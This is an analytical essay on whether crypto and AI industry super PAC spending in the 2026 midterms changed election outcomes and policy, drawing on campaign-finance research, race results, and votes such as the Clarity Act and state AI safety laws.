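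Levitt found that an extra $100,000, worth about $250,000 today, gained a candidate roughly a third of a percentage point. Earlier estimates for challengers had been about ten times as large. His method has weaknesses. Candidates who lose badly seldom run again, so rematches are unusual races, and a scandal between the two elections could change both the money and the vote. But even an effect this small could matter in a close race. At that rate, $1 million in today's money would move the vote by a little over one point, about the margin by which Nida Allam lost her House primary in North Carolina.

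Experiments avoid selection bias because researchers randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analyzed 40 such experiments and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect of contact on whom people voted for in a general election was zero. They found exceptions when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters. Campaigns could also persuade people long before election day, but the effect wore off.

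Most of those experiments tested letters, phone calls and home visits. Super PACs spend heavily on television and online advertising, for which Kalla and Broockman had far less evidence. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied television in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), which covers contests from president down to state treasurer between 2000 and 2018. One of their methods compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a television market border. Residents of the two counties may vote in the same race but receive different stations, so those in one county see many more advertisements for a candidate than those in the other.

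They found that advertising shifted votes, mainly by persuading people rather than getting supporters to turn out. The effect was much larger in lower-level races than in presidential ones. This supports the objection to Andreessen's use of the Clinton and Harris campaigns as evidence.

Newer experiments are much bigger. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied how an $8.9 million online advertising campaign against Donald Trump affected two million voters in five states in 2020. The advertisements had no detectable effect on overall turnout. They raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and may have lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The study measured whether people voted, so it can't show whether the advertisements changed whom they voted for.

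*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Luke Hewitt and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 tests that campaigns had run on 617 advertisements, with more than 500,000 respondents. Some advertisements worked better than others, but the usual theories of persuasion were poor at predicting which. A campaign that can afford to test many versions and show the best one widely gets more from its money. That helps a donor like Andreessen Horowitz, whose networks run dozens of campaigns at once.

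### Why primaries may differ

Most voters in a general election know which party they prefer before they know anything about the candidates. They can't rely on that preference in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party. Many of the names are unfamiliar, and voters may first learn about a candidate from an advertisement. Fewer people also vote in primaries, so a campaign needs to persuade fewer of them.

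Kalla and Broockman found persuasive effects in primaries and ballot measure votes, where party labels help voters less. In their experiments from the 2020 campaign, messages about Biden moved voters more than messages about Trump, whom voters already knew well. If unfamiliarity is what matters, a House primary with five little-known candidates is among the best places in American politics to spend money.

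The timing of the spending also matters. In 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let Alan Gerber and colleagues decide at random when and where to run about $2 million of television and radio advertising. The television ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect soon faded. Spending is therefore more likely to change a result if it comes late or continues until the vote.

None of this shows that a super PAC can choose the winner of a primary. Researchers have run far fewer experiments in primaries than in general elections, and serious primary candidates often have well-funded support too. But Scarborough's example was a primary, so the estimate of zero from general elections is the wrong evidence to use against him.

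### Alabama's Republican Senate primary

Fairshake's Republican arm spent $5 million on advertising for Barry Moore, who came first of seven candidates on 19 May with 39.18 percent of the vote (Knowles, 2026, *Barry Moore defeats Jared Hudson in runoff*). Jared Hudson, a former Navy SEAL, took 25.63 percent. Steve Marshall, the state's attorney general, finished about 5,300 votes behind Hudson and missed the runoff.

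Only Hudson fits Scarborough's phrase "three unknowns". Marshall held statewide office, and *Trump-backed Moore wins GOP runoff for US Senate in Alabama* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, called him a "big-name contender". He was the best-known state official but lost to Moore, a congressman from one corner of Alabama, and a defender of Scarborough could cite that result. But Hudson also beat Marshall, even though Fairshake's money backed Moore.

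Trump's endorsement, which the crypto advertisements publicised, is the obvious alternative explanation for Moore's result. Moore had backed Trump's first presidential campaign early on. Trump's choices won most of that year's Republican primaries, though his candidate for governor of Iowa lost.

Moore led Hudson by more than 13 points, so the advertisements would have needed to move nearly 7 percent of voters from Hudson to Moore to account for the lead. Divided among Alabama's seven congressional districts, $5 million is about $700,000 each. At Levitt's rate, that would have been worth roughly one point.

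Levitt studied general elections, so the true figure for a primary might be several times higher, but it would probably still fall short of Moore's lead. This crude estimate suggests that the crypto money enlarged the lead but didn't create it.

When Scarborough spoke, the spending had helped Moore reach a runoff that he could still have lost. Moore won it on 16 June by 55.8 percent to 44.2, with more than 310,000 votes cast.

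### The campaign against Alex Bores

New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, is a harder test because Leading the Future was trying to defeat a candidate many donors wanted to win. Jerry Nadler was giving up the safely Democratic seat, so the primary on 23 June would effectively choose his successor.

Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) described it as one of the country's first major AI safety bills and noted that Bores had resisted the industry's efforts to weaken it.

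Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would keep him out of Congress because of the bill. It also promised to oppose politicians in other states who got in the way of American leadership on AI, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, had spent over $2.4 million on the attacks by early April, nearly $3.3 million by 21 May and $8.2 million by the end of the campaign. It spent about three-fifths of the money in the last five weeks, which fits the research showing that the effects of advertisements fade. The advertisements attacked the candidate's past work in technology and barely mentioned AI.

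Far more money went to defending Bores. According to Politico, competing super PACs that favour strict AI rules spent more than $18 million on advertisements for him, including about $12 million from Public First's network. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) put Public First's share at about $15 million.

Published totals for the race differ mostly because they cover different groups.

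| Total | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| $8.2 million | Leading the Future's spending against Bores |
| $21.3 million | Leading the Future and Public First together |
| About $27 million | All AI and crypto super PACs in the race |
| Over $40 million | All outside groups |

The second figure is Sledge's, and the third is from Lake, who called the contest a proxy war between groups aligned with Anthropic and OpenAI. The difference between the two most likely comes from other committees' spending on Bores's side, such as Chris Larsen's You Can Push Back. Adding $8.2 million to Politico's "more than $18 million" gives a little over $26 million, which is close.

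White's tracker supports this explanation. She reported that crypto and AI super PACs had put a combined $105.6 million into the Manhattan race and the Senate races in Ohio and Nebraska. Subtracting her figures for Ohio ($64.2 million) and Nebraska (about $14.1 million) leaves $27.3 million for Manhattan. The other $13 million or so of outside money there came from groups that neither industry funded.

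Bores finished a close second of five. The winner, Micah Lasher, was also a state assemblyman and had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. He supported a moratorium on building data centres, which Bores did not. Lasher may therefore be harder on the industry in Congress than Bores would have been, a poor result for Leading the Future if it spent $8.2 million opposing Bores to get a friendlier vote.

### Whether the attacks helped Bores

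Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argued that the attacks had helped Bores. He said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat", as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported the next day.

Piper (2026) had reached much the same view on the eve of the primary, arguing in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the crypto method worked because few voters think about crypto, whereas Americans were starting to care a great deal about AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump who was about to join OpenAI, wrote after the vote that it would not be crazy to say Leading the Future should have supported Bores.

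Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Politico in response that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed".

Calvin's polling claim is weaker evidence than it sounds. Early polls of a crowded primary mostly measure name recognition, and it is not unusual for a state legislator to start in single digits and rise once he campaigns. Outside groups also spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him. His rise could have come from the advertisements supporting him, his own campaign or sympathy over the attacks.

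But the attacks partly caused the supporting money, which makes a version of Calvin's argument more convincing. The attack advertisements may well have lost Bores votes among the people who saw them, but they also made him nationally known and gave donors who feared the industry a reason to pay for his defence. Depending on how much of that $18 million would have arrived anyway, Leading the Future's attacks could have helped him overall even if every advertisement lost him votes among its viewers.

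The network's conduct suggests that it did not think the result worth repeating. Its spokesmen said nothing about Bores's defeat, and one person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale. Two days after the primary, it announced $600,000 to support Jay Feely, a Republican in Arizona. The silence might just be courtesy or prudence after an unpopular victory, but a group that believed it had found a cheap way to beat opponents would presumably have looked for another opponent to attack.

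### Fairshake's 86 wins

After the November election, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White sorted the races by how competitive they were and found a very different result.

| Measure | Fairshake's result |
| --- | --- |
| All races, by its own count | 86 of 93 |
| Races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 |
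| Competitive races | 10 of 18 |
| Competitive general-election races alone | 1 of 4 |
| Money spent on candidates who lost | about half of $154.5 million |

White's two main categories add up to 84 wins in 92 races, slightly fewer than Fairshake claimed, but the difference is too small to matter. The total depends little on the money. If the favourites Fairshake backed had won without its help and the 18 close races had been coin tosses, the network would have expected 83 wins, one fewer than it got.

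Such a record is also cheap to improve. Before the election, White found that crypto groups had made nearly identical buys of about $150,000 in each of 26 seats, for a total of around $3.9 million. If all 26 candidates won, the groups would have added those victories to their record for about 6 percent of what the industry spent on one race it lost in Ohio.

Across both industries, safe bets made up 61 percent of races but received 18 percent of the spending, while competitive races made up 26 percent of races and received 72 percent. A win rate counts every race equally, so it mostly reflects the safe bets, where the networks spent least per race.

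Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, also favored likely winners in 2024. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that 32 of the 39 candidates it endorsed were already in office and 27 had at least a 90 percent chance of winning. She thinks small donations to near-certain winners reward loyalty and improve the donors' record of backing winners.

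Counting dollars can also mislead, because one expensive race can dominate the total. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that crypto super PACs spent more than $40 million supporting Senator Jon Husted of Ohio and $24 million opposing Sherrod Brown, who won. Fairshake spent about $56 million of that money. Without Ohio, only about a fifth of the network's spending would have gone to the losing side.

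Ohio's Senate race comes close to one of Levitt's rematches. Brown lost his seat in 2024, when the industry spent $40 million against him, and Fairshake took credit for his defeat. In 2026 he ran in the same state, the industry spent 60 percent more, and he won. His opponent and the national mood were different, so the comparison cannot show that the money had no effect. Brown might have won by more without it. But his win does make Fairshake's claim to have ended his career in 2024 look doubtful, since Republicans were doing well that year with or without crypto money.

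The national mood also makes the rest of the record harder to interpret. On the morning after the election, White counted twelve competitive races in which the crypto or AI industries had spent money. The industries' side had lost nine, and all nine losers were Republicans. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the same election, so the candidates the industries backed would have done badly even without the money.

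Many of those losses also had little to do with Andreessen Horowitz. In Iowa and Texas, the crypto money came from super PACs outside Fairshake, and in Maine a separate conservative AI group paid for the advertisements. But the firm's networks were heavily involved in Ohio, in South Carolina, and in the Wisconsin district where Bryan Steil, chairman of the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost his seat.

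Fairshake did better in primaries. Excluding the four close general-election races from its 18, it won nine of 14, or 64 percent. By White's count, the crypto industry as a whole spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of that, also about 64 percent, went to the winning side. In Kentucky, Andy Barr won the Republican Senate nomination with the network's help.

Fairshake spent about $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, and she won by nearly 8 points. La Shawn Ford in Illinois and Oliver Gilbert in Florida each won despite more than $2 million of opposing crypto spending. The money had a better chance of changing a result in primaries, as one would expect from the research, but a 64 percent success rate is not far above what luck alone would produce in 14 races.

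### Leading the Future's record

The AI network also advertised its successes. In April, Fox News reported that the network would spend $1.5 million on three more Republicans after a string of primary wins. Representative Ted Lieu's website lists 25 primary wins and one loss for the candidates the network supported. That tally leaves out the defeat of Bores, which would count as another success for the network.

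Many of these candidates had other advantages. Trump had already endorsed two of the three Republicans in the April announcement. Shaw noted that the Democrats the network supported included sitting House members such as Josh Gottheimer and Yvette Clarke, and incumbents rarely lose primaries. Clarke had also proposed new AI regulations, so it would be odd for the network to claim her victory as a win for its policies.

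The network had a harder time in November. The results below, from Sataua and White, cover four close races where the network spent money during the cycle. The Montana and North Carolina figures are from the night the Republicans conceded.

| Race | Candidate the network backed | Amount | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham, Republican | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
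| Montana 1st District | Aaron Flint, Republican | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina 1st District | Laurie Buckhout, Republican | $509,000, in the primary | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida 25th District | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |

The Montana race shows that backing likely winners doesn't always work. In April, when the network backed by Andreessen Horowitz entered Flint's primary, Fox News called his district reliably Republican. The network's money may have helped him win the nomination, but a Democrat holds the seat.

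Public First had mixed results too. It spent $857,000 backing Moskowitz's losing opponent in Florida, but it also spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. The Democrat won in both districts, so it is hard to read the results as a judgment on either network's view of AI.

### Why the AI networks avoided close races

The two networks could have tried much harder to influence the general election. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries and only $8.5 million on the general election by late October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Sledge found that 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which works out at about $3 million. By contrast, about 42 percent of all crypto spending went to the four close general-election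 races in which Fairshake took part.

Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in cash in its latest report, but it had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October. About 31 percent of that went to competitive contests, almost all of it to support Graham in South Carolina, according to a summary of Sledge's analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Public First had spent nothing on the general election until a few days before that date.

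Sledge and the campaign finance experts he interviewed blamed public hostility to AI, which was widespread. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that opposition to data centres helped shape several of the year's main races.

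A poll by Data for Progress suggested that the networks' support could hurt a candidate. About three-quarters of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said that knowing a candidate had help from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to support that candidate. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI rules, commissioned the poll. People also find it easy to disapprove of a super PAC in a survey, and few voters learn who paid for an advertisement. Graham's opponent made sure voters knew, which may be why that race worried the industry's strategists so much.

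A less dramatic explanation is that a group focused on one issue has no strong reason to care which party wins a swing seat, and that primary voters choose the next member for a safe seat. If advertising persuades few people in general elections, as Kalla and Broockman found, it makes sense to spend early and then stop. On this view, the networks would have spent in much the same way if AI had been popular with voters.

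That explanation fits the primary spending well but the rest poorly. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where it could not have expected to change the result. Stan reported that it finished the cycle with just over $20 million unspent. Some of its allies had lost enthusiasm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Carson claimed that pressure from Public First had led OpenAI to distance itself from the network.

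Hostility to AI probably explains why the network held back, but there is weaker evidence that it decided elections. Axios found in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. Andrews won South Carolina on a day when Democrats also took Senate seats in Kansas, Iowa and Texas, so she might also have beaten a Republican who had no AI money. Fairshake lost three of its four close general-election races even though, as Piper observed, most voters pay little attention to crypto.

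## Does the money change policy without changing who wins?

Fairshake lost three of its four close general-election races in 2026, but Andreessen Horowitz's money could still have influenced policy. Officials may give donors a hearing that other people don't get. Legislators may also leave an industry alone because they fear that its super PAC will attack them next. Political scientists have tested the first idea with an experiment. The second rests mostly on theory, along with a mixed record of laws passed, weakened and blocked, much of which could have other explanations.

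### An experiment on access

Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, and politicians like meeting people who agree with them, so donors would get more meetings than other people even if their money had no effect. But if donors concentrate on legislators whose support is in doubt, the recipients will look less friendly than their colleagues, which will hide a real effect of the money.

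*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, a field experiment by Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, avoided both problems by controlling what congressional offices knew. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked for meetings with 191 members of the House, all from one party, who had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district it had lined up about a dozen of its own members, who had all donated to political campaigns.

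The researchers sorted similar offices into groups of three and randomly chose one from each group. CREDO's email to that office described the visitors as "local campaign donors", while its emails to the other two described them as "local constituents". The emails were otherwise identical. CREDO didn't include names or donation amounts, or suggest that the visitors had donated to the member they wanted to see.

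| Most senior person the office offered | Told "constituents" | Told "donors" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Member or any senior aide | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, but they were more than three times as likely to get one with somebody senior. Chance alone would rarely produce the gaps in the second and third rows. The evidence is weaker for meetings with members of Congress themselves. If the word "donors" had made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed for members would still have appeared about 7 percent of the time.

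The percentages are based on small numbers. Of the about 64 offices that were told the visitors were donors, eight offered a meeting with the member or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127. It is therefore much clearer that an effect exists than how large it is.

Kalla and Broockman also could not tell why the offices behaved this way. A scheduler might have hoped for a donation, or assumed that donors know more about policy or care more about the bill. The experiment also did not show that the meetings changed any policy. Nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion of each group, which is too few to support a conclusion either way.

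The offices gave better treatment to people who had made political donations, not necessarily to them. If legislators treat big donors the same way, both those Fairshake helped and those it ignored would be keen to please it, so comparing the two groups would miss much of its influence.

Unlike ordinary constituents, Andreessen and Horowitz can probably see a senator without giving anything, because their firm is so large. They met several top officials even under President Biden. According to the Revolving Door Project, Andreessen said in December 2024 that he was spending half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, helping with hiring and policy. He had given $4.5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC that year, but he had also endorsed Trump publicly and knew many people in the industry whom the new administration might hire, so the donation may have been only part of the reason he was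 welcome.

### How a threat can work without being carried out

*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) starts from the old puzzle of why industries give so little to politicians when the favours they supposedly buy are worth so much. The federal sugar programme was worth about $1 billion to American producers in 1998. The industry's political committees gave $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle, about 0.15 percent of what the programme earned producers in the same period.

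Chamon and Kaplan argue that an industry can also gain from money it doesn't spend. In their model, two candidates want only to win, and an interest group cares about one policy that voters mildly dislike. A candidate loses some votes by supporting the policy and gains votes from campaign money. In earlier models, the group could offer a candidate money in exchange for support. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, it can also threaten to fund the opponent if the candidate refuses.

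Suppose the group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses its requests. Refusing would lose her the $2,000 and give her opponent $10,000, so she will do as much for the group as she would for an ordinary gift of $12,000. The group gives the weaker candidate nothing, but if he refuses, it will raise its gift to his opponent from $2,000 to $10,000, so he will do as much as he would for an $8,000 gift. In total, the group spends $2,000 and gets the support that $20,000 in ordinary gifts would buy.

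The model predicts that such a group will never fund both sides in the same race, and that it will give mainly to candidates who are almost sure to win and rely on threats in close races. House elections from 1984 to 1990 fit these predictions fairly well. Groups that gave to both parties seldom gave to two opponents, even in the closest races, where standard models predict that they would split their money evenly. They gave most to candidates who won easily.

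Fairshake's near-identical purchases of about $150,000 in safe seats also look like this, but the roughly $56 million it spent on Ohio's Senate race doesn't, because in the model every threat succeeds and the group never has to carry one out. Sherrod Brown's long record may have made any promise from him hard to believe, in which case the network could only try to beat him. The network may also have been spending to impress other senators, which the model leaves out because it has only one group and one election.

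Chamon and Kaplan concede that explicit threats are hard to document. Their main example of retaliation is the tobacco industry, which split its donations almost equally between the parties in 1990. Democrats then supported a series of laws and lawsuits against the industry, and by 1998 their share had fallen to 21 percent, while the industry's total giving had risen almost fourfold.

The sugar calculation also depends on a threat that was believable only if hardly any House members tested it. Eleven of the industry's committees had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most each could legally give one candidate. Together they could threaten any member with $110,000 in donations to an opponent, or $48 million across all 435 seats. But the industry's committees held only about $800,000 in total, enough to carry out the full threat in seven races.

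Super PACs can spend without limit. The model implies that the 2010 court rulings gave interest groups more influence, even where a large group spends less because its threats are now enough. But a group can still threaten to spend in more races than it can afford. The $170 million Fairshake had in March 2026 could pay for only a few campaigns as expensive as the one in Ohio.

### Forty legislators and a fund that can punish two

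In a hypothetical example, a fund can afford to attack two of the 40 legislators who are deciding whether to support a rule it opposes. If more than two support the rule, the fund picks two of them at random. A legislator who supports it alone is certain to be attacked, but if all 40 support it, each faces a 5 percent risk.

Each rebel's risk of losing their seat to an attack by the fund also depends on how often those attacks succeed. The last two columns show this risk if half of the attacks succeed and if one in ten does.

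| Legislators who defy the fund | Risk of attack | Risk of losing if half of attacks succeed | Risk of losing if one in ten succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| 10 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 40 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

Suppose each legislator would accept a 20 percent risk of losing their seat to vote as they think right. If half the attacks succeed, five legislators who rebel together would each be within that limit, but nobody wants to be first. All 40 may stay quiet even though they all support the rule. The fund would then spend nothing, and its filings would show no sign that it had affected the vote.

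The first punishments matter because legislators don't yet know whether the fund's donors will carry out their threats. Attacking a legislator after a vote can't undo it, so a donor who cared only about that vote would keep the money. A donor who attacks anyway shows other legislators that they can expect the same. On this reasoning, the $40 million the crypto industry spent against Brown in 2024 could have been worthwhile even if he would have lost without it, provided other senators believed the money had caused his defeat.

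Visible defeats weaken the fund's threat. If legislators think that only one attack in ten succeeds, a lone rebel's risk falls from 50 percent to 10, which all 40 would accept. The fund then deters no one, even if it has as much money as before. Brown's return in 2026 could weaken Fairshake in this way. White argues that much of the super PACs' leverage came from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that the midterms greatly reduced it.

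Members who defy a threat are also safer when they act together. A party leader who can get ten members to vote together cuts each member's risk to a fifth of what they would face alone, without spending anything on their defence. A threat should therefore work best on scattered individuals and worst on a party that has decided to vote together.

Real legislators may be more cautious than those in the example. Even an attack that fails can mean months of hostile advertising and extra fundraising. A legislator with no strong view on stablecoins might reasonably want to avoid that, even if the risk were well below 20 percent.

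### Crypto's results in Washington

The industry's clearest success is the Genius Act of 2025, which regulates stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, such as one dollar. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, later praised the law's "light-touch approach", according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

Republicans controlled both chambers and President Trump wanted the law, which is enough to explain most Republican votes. The money is more likely to have influenced the 18 Democrats who voted for the law in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome opposition. Those Democrats had just watched Brown lose his seat, but they could also have voted for it because they sincerely thought some federal rules for stablecoins were better than none.

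The next bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (Clarity Act), was a better test. It would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and give the CFTC the larger part. Critics saw this as a way to escape close supervision, because the CFTC is a much smaller agency. A Coinbase executive replied that tens of millions of Americans already own crypto products without clear oversight (NPR, *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026). The House had passed a version of the bill in 2025.

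On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on whether to take the bill up, 11 votes short of the 60 it needed. No Democrat voted yes. Four Republicans voted no, but one, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, did so only as a procedural step. If he is counted as a supporter, the bill had 50 votes and needed ten Democrats.

The vote is strong evidence against the idea that crypto money controlled the Senate. *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026), a critical article in the left-leaning American Prospect, reports that the industry had by then put $206 million into the midterms, more than any other corporate interest. The senators voted seven weeks before the election, so Fairshake still had time to punish those who opposed the bill. Jon Ossoff, a Democrat seeking re-election in closely divided Georgia, and Susan Collins, a Republican in a tight race in Maine, both voted no. Ruben Gallego and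 Elissa Slotkin did not vote for the bill either, although Fairshake had spent about $10 million on each in 2024.

Davis-Diver concludes that most of the industry's threats were empty. The Democrats' unity may be a better explanation, since the network couldn't attack all of them at once. They also had a popular reason to refuse. Crypto in America's *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (2026) had reported five days earlier that many of them would support the bill only if it included stronger ethics rules covering Trump's own crypto business. Tillis and Gallego had proposed barring federal elected officials from issuing digital assets and making them sell related holdings or put them in a blind trust. The White House had not replied since late July.

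Some of the senators who voted against the industry objected more to Trump's profits than to the industry itself. The Republicans who opposed the bill were worried about its effect on lending by community banks, which have their own lobby. Without these two objections, the same money might have looked far more powerful.

The vote was also only on starting debate, and the Senate had not voted on final passage, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026). In mid-November it was still unclear whether the bill could pass before the new Congress took over in January, according to Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026). If it doesn't, its supporters will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control, after a campaign in which Fairshake spent most of its general-election money helping Republicans.

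Crypto companies did better with the executive branch. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in early 2025, and NPR describes a radical change from the agency's aggressive approach under Biden. The SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, had advised the industry.

The firm's midterm donations cannot explain the end of the Coinbase case, because nearly all of them came later. The main exception, more than $23 million given the day after the 2024 election, went to super PACs that work on congressional races. The industry's support for Trump in 2024 is a more plausible cause, but he had promised friendlier treatment during the campaign and had a family stake in crypto. A new president who disagreed with Biden's SEC could have dropped the case without any donation. Comparing the agency's treatment of Coinbase with its treatment of crypto companies that gave nothing would help show whether donations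 mattered.

### AI policy in Washington

The AI donors' first big chance to block state rules was the ten-year ban proposed in 2025, which the Senate removed. Leading the Future didn't launch until August of that year, so the defeat is weak evidence of whether its money works. It does show that support from the firm, OpenAI and people worried about China was not enough by itself.

Stan reported that a single national framework was still the super PACs' central demand in July 2026. By then, the firm and its founders had made all their gifts to Leading the Future, but Congress had not passed the law they wanted.

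Trump had already given Andreessen Horowitz part of what it wanted. In November 2025, Andreessen wrote on X that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer". The next month, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge "cumbersome" state AI regulations. The Revolving Door Project says Bloomberg found that the firm had helped shape the order. It also cites a former White House official's claim that the firm's chief lobbyist could veto proposals on AI.

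The order is much weaker than a law. A president can have agencies sue a state or attach conditions to some federal money, but cannot repeal a state law. The next president can also withdraw the order.

The firm appears to have influenced the order's content, but it is harder to show that its donations were the reason. Trump had cancelled Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office, as he had promised in his platform, and his administration often described AI as a race with China. Officials who held those views would have had reason to ask a large AI investor for advice even without the donations. Half of the $12 million for MAGA Inc. arrived in March 2026, three months after Trump signed the order. That half cannot have persuaded him to sign, though it might have been a reward or an attempt to keep the firm's influence.

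Lobbying is another rival explanation. From 2023 to 2025 the firm spent $6.24 million on federal lobbying, including at the health department. In December 2025 an office of that department proposed to stop requiring health software developers to disclose how they build and test AI tools and what risks the tools may pose to patients. Casey Ross, a reporter at the health news site STAT, called the proposal one way Trump was keeping his promise to the technology figures who had backed him. The proposal also fits Trump's general wish to cut regulation and would benefit many software companies besides the firm's.

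Fear of China can also come partly from the money. A legislator who repeatedly hears from lobbyists and industry-funded campaigns that state rules would help China can come to sincerely believe it. The money has then changed policy without anyone being bought or frightened.

### State AI laws

New York's RAISE Act is the critics' best example. Leading the Future named the bill's co-author, Alex Bores, as its first target in November 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill the next month, but only after Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and others had lobbied for changes that, according to the Revolving Door Project, narrowed it significantly.

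The order of events fits ordinary lobbying as well as it fits a threat. The firm paid a New York lobbying company $50,000 to work on the bill, and OpenAI and others were pressing for changes at the same time. The governor might also have thought the original text went too far. The industry failed to stop the law, so a threat could at most have weakened it.

California's record is a useful comparison because some of it predates the AI super PACs. In 2024, about a year before Leading the Future launched, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models that the firm had paid a lobbying company about $130,000 to oppose. In autumn 2025, after the launch, Newsom vetoed an AI child safety bill that the firm opposed but signed SB 53, a transparency law for large developers that the firm had also lobbied against. The firm evidently didn't need an AI super PAC to get vetoes,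 nor did having one guarantee them.

Groups that the firm backs disagreed over SB 315, Illinois's counterpart to the RAISE Act. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor J.B. Pritzker had said by July 2026 that he would sign it. Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, supported it, while the American Innovators Network criticised it. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for the news site Puck, thought this suggested that the firm was hedging.

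If attacking Bores was meant to stop other states from copying his bill, it failed in Illinois. But legislators who voted for SB 315 had the public support of Leading the Future's own nonprofit, so they weren't taking the risk he took. A state that passed a rule the whole network opposed would be better evidence that legislators were no longer afraid.

### Who says that legislators are afraid?

White, Matt Sledge and John O'Farrell describe this fear most plainly, but none of them is a legislator. Marc Veasey, a legislator, was more dismissive of the super PACs' power.

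A legislator who fears the industry's spending has good reason not to admit it, because that would mean telling voters that a donor had decided how their representative behaved. Legislators who already oppose the industry can speak more freely, but they gain by making their colleagues look intimidated. Public statements will therefore tend to come from those least affected, and a lack of admissions is weak evidence that nobody is afraid.

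Behaviour is a better guide, though it can be ambiguous too. Sherrod Brown said relatively little about crypto in 2026, perhaps because he feared more attacks or because he found that Ohio voters cared more about prices. If he kept quiet to avoid attacks, it didn't work, because Fairshake still spent tens of millions of dollars against him.

### Telling a bought vote from a sincere one

The Campaign Legal Center says super PAC spending can decide whether a new member of Congress supports a bill that the member's corporate backers oppose. But a donor who picks candidates carefully will back many who already agree with the donor. When one of them votes as the donor hoped, the money may have helped the candidate get elected, but it didn't change the candidate's mind.

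A change in one legislator's position is more informative than a comparison between legislators. If a legislator supported strict AI rules, saw a colleague attacked, and then opposed the same rules without new facts or a change in local opinion, it would be reasonable to suspect fear. The suspicion would be stronger if the legislator faced a difficult primary and colleagues in safer seats kept their positions.

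Members who are leaving office provide another comparison because a super PAC can't threaten their re-election. If they often break with colleagues who used to vote the same way, the desire to keep their seats is probably affecting how those colleagues vote. Tillis, for example, was retiring when he helped write the ethics proposal that the White House ignored. But in that case, a Republican worried about re-election would have feared Trump more than a super PAC.

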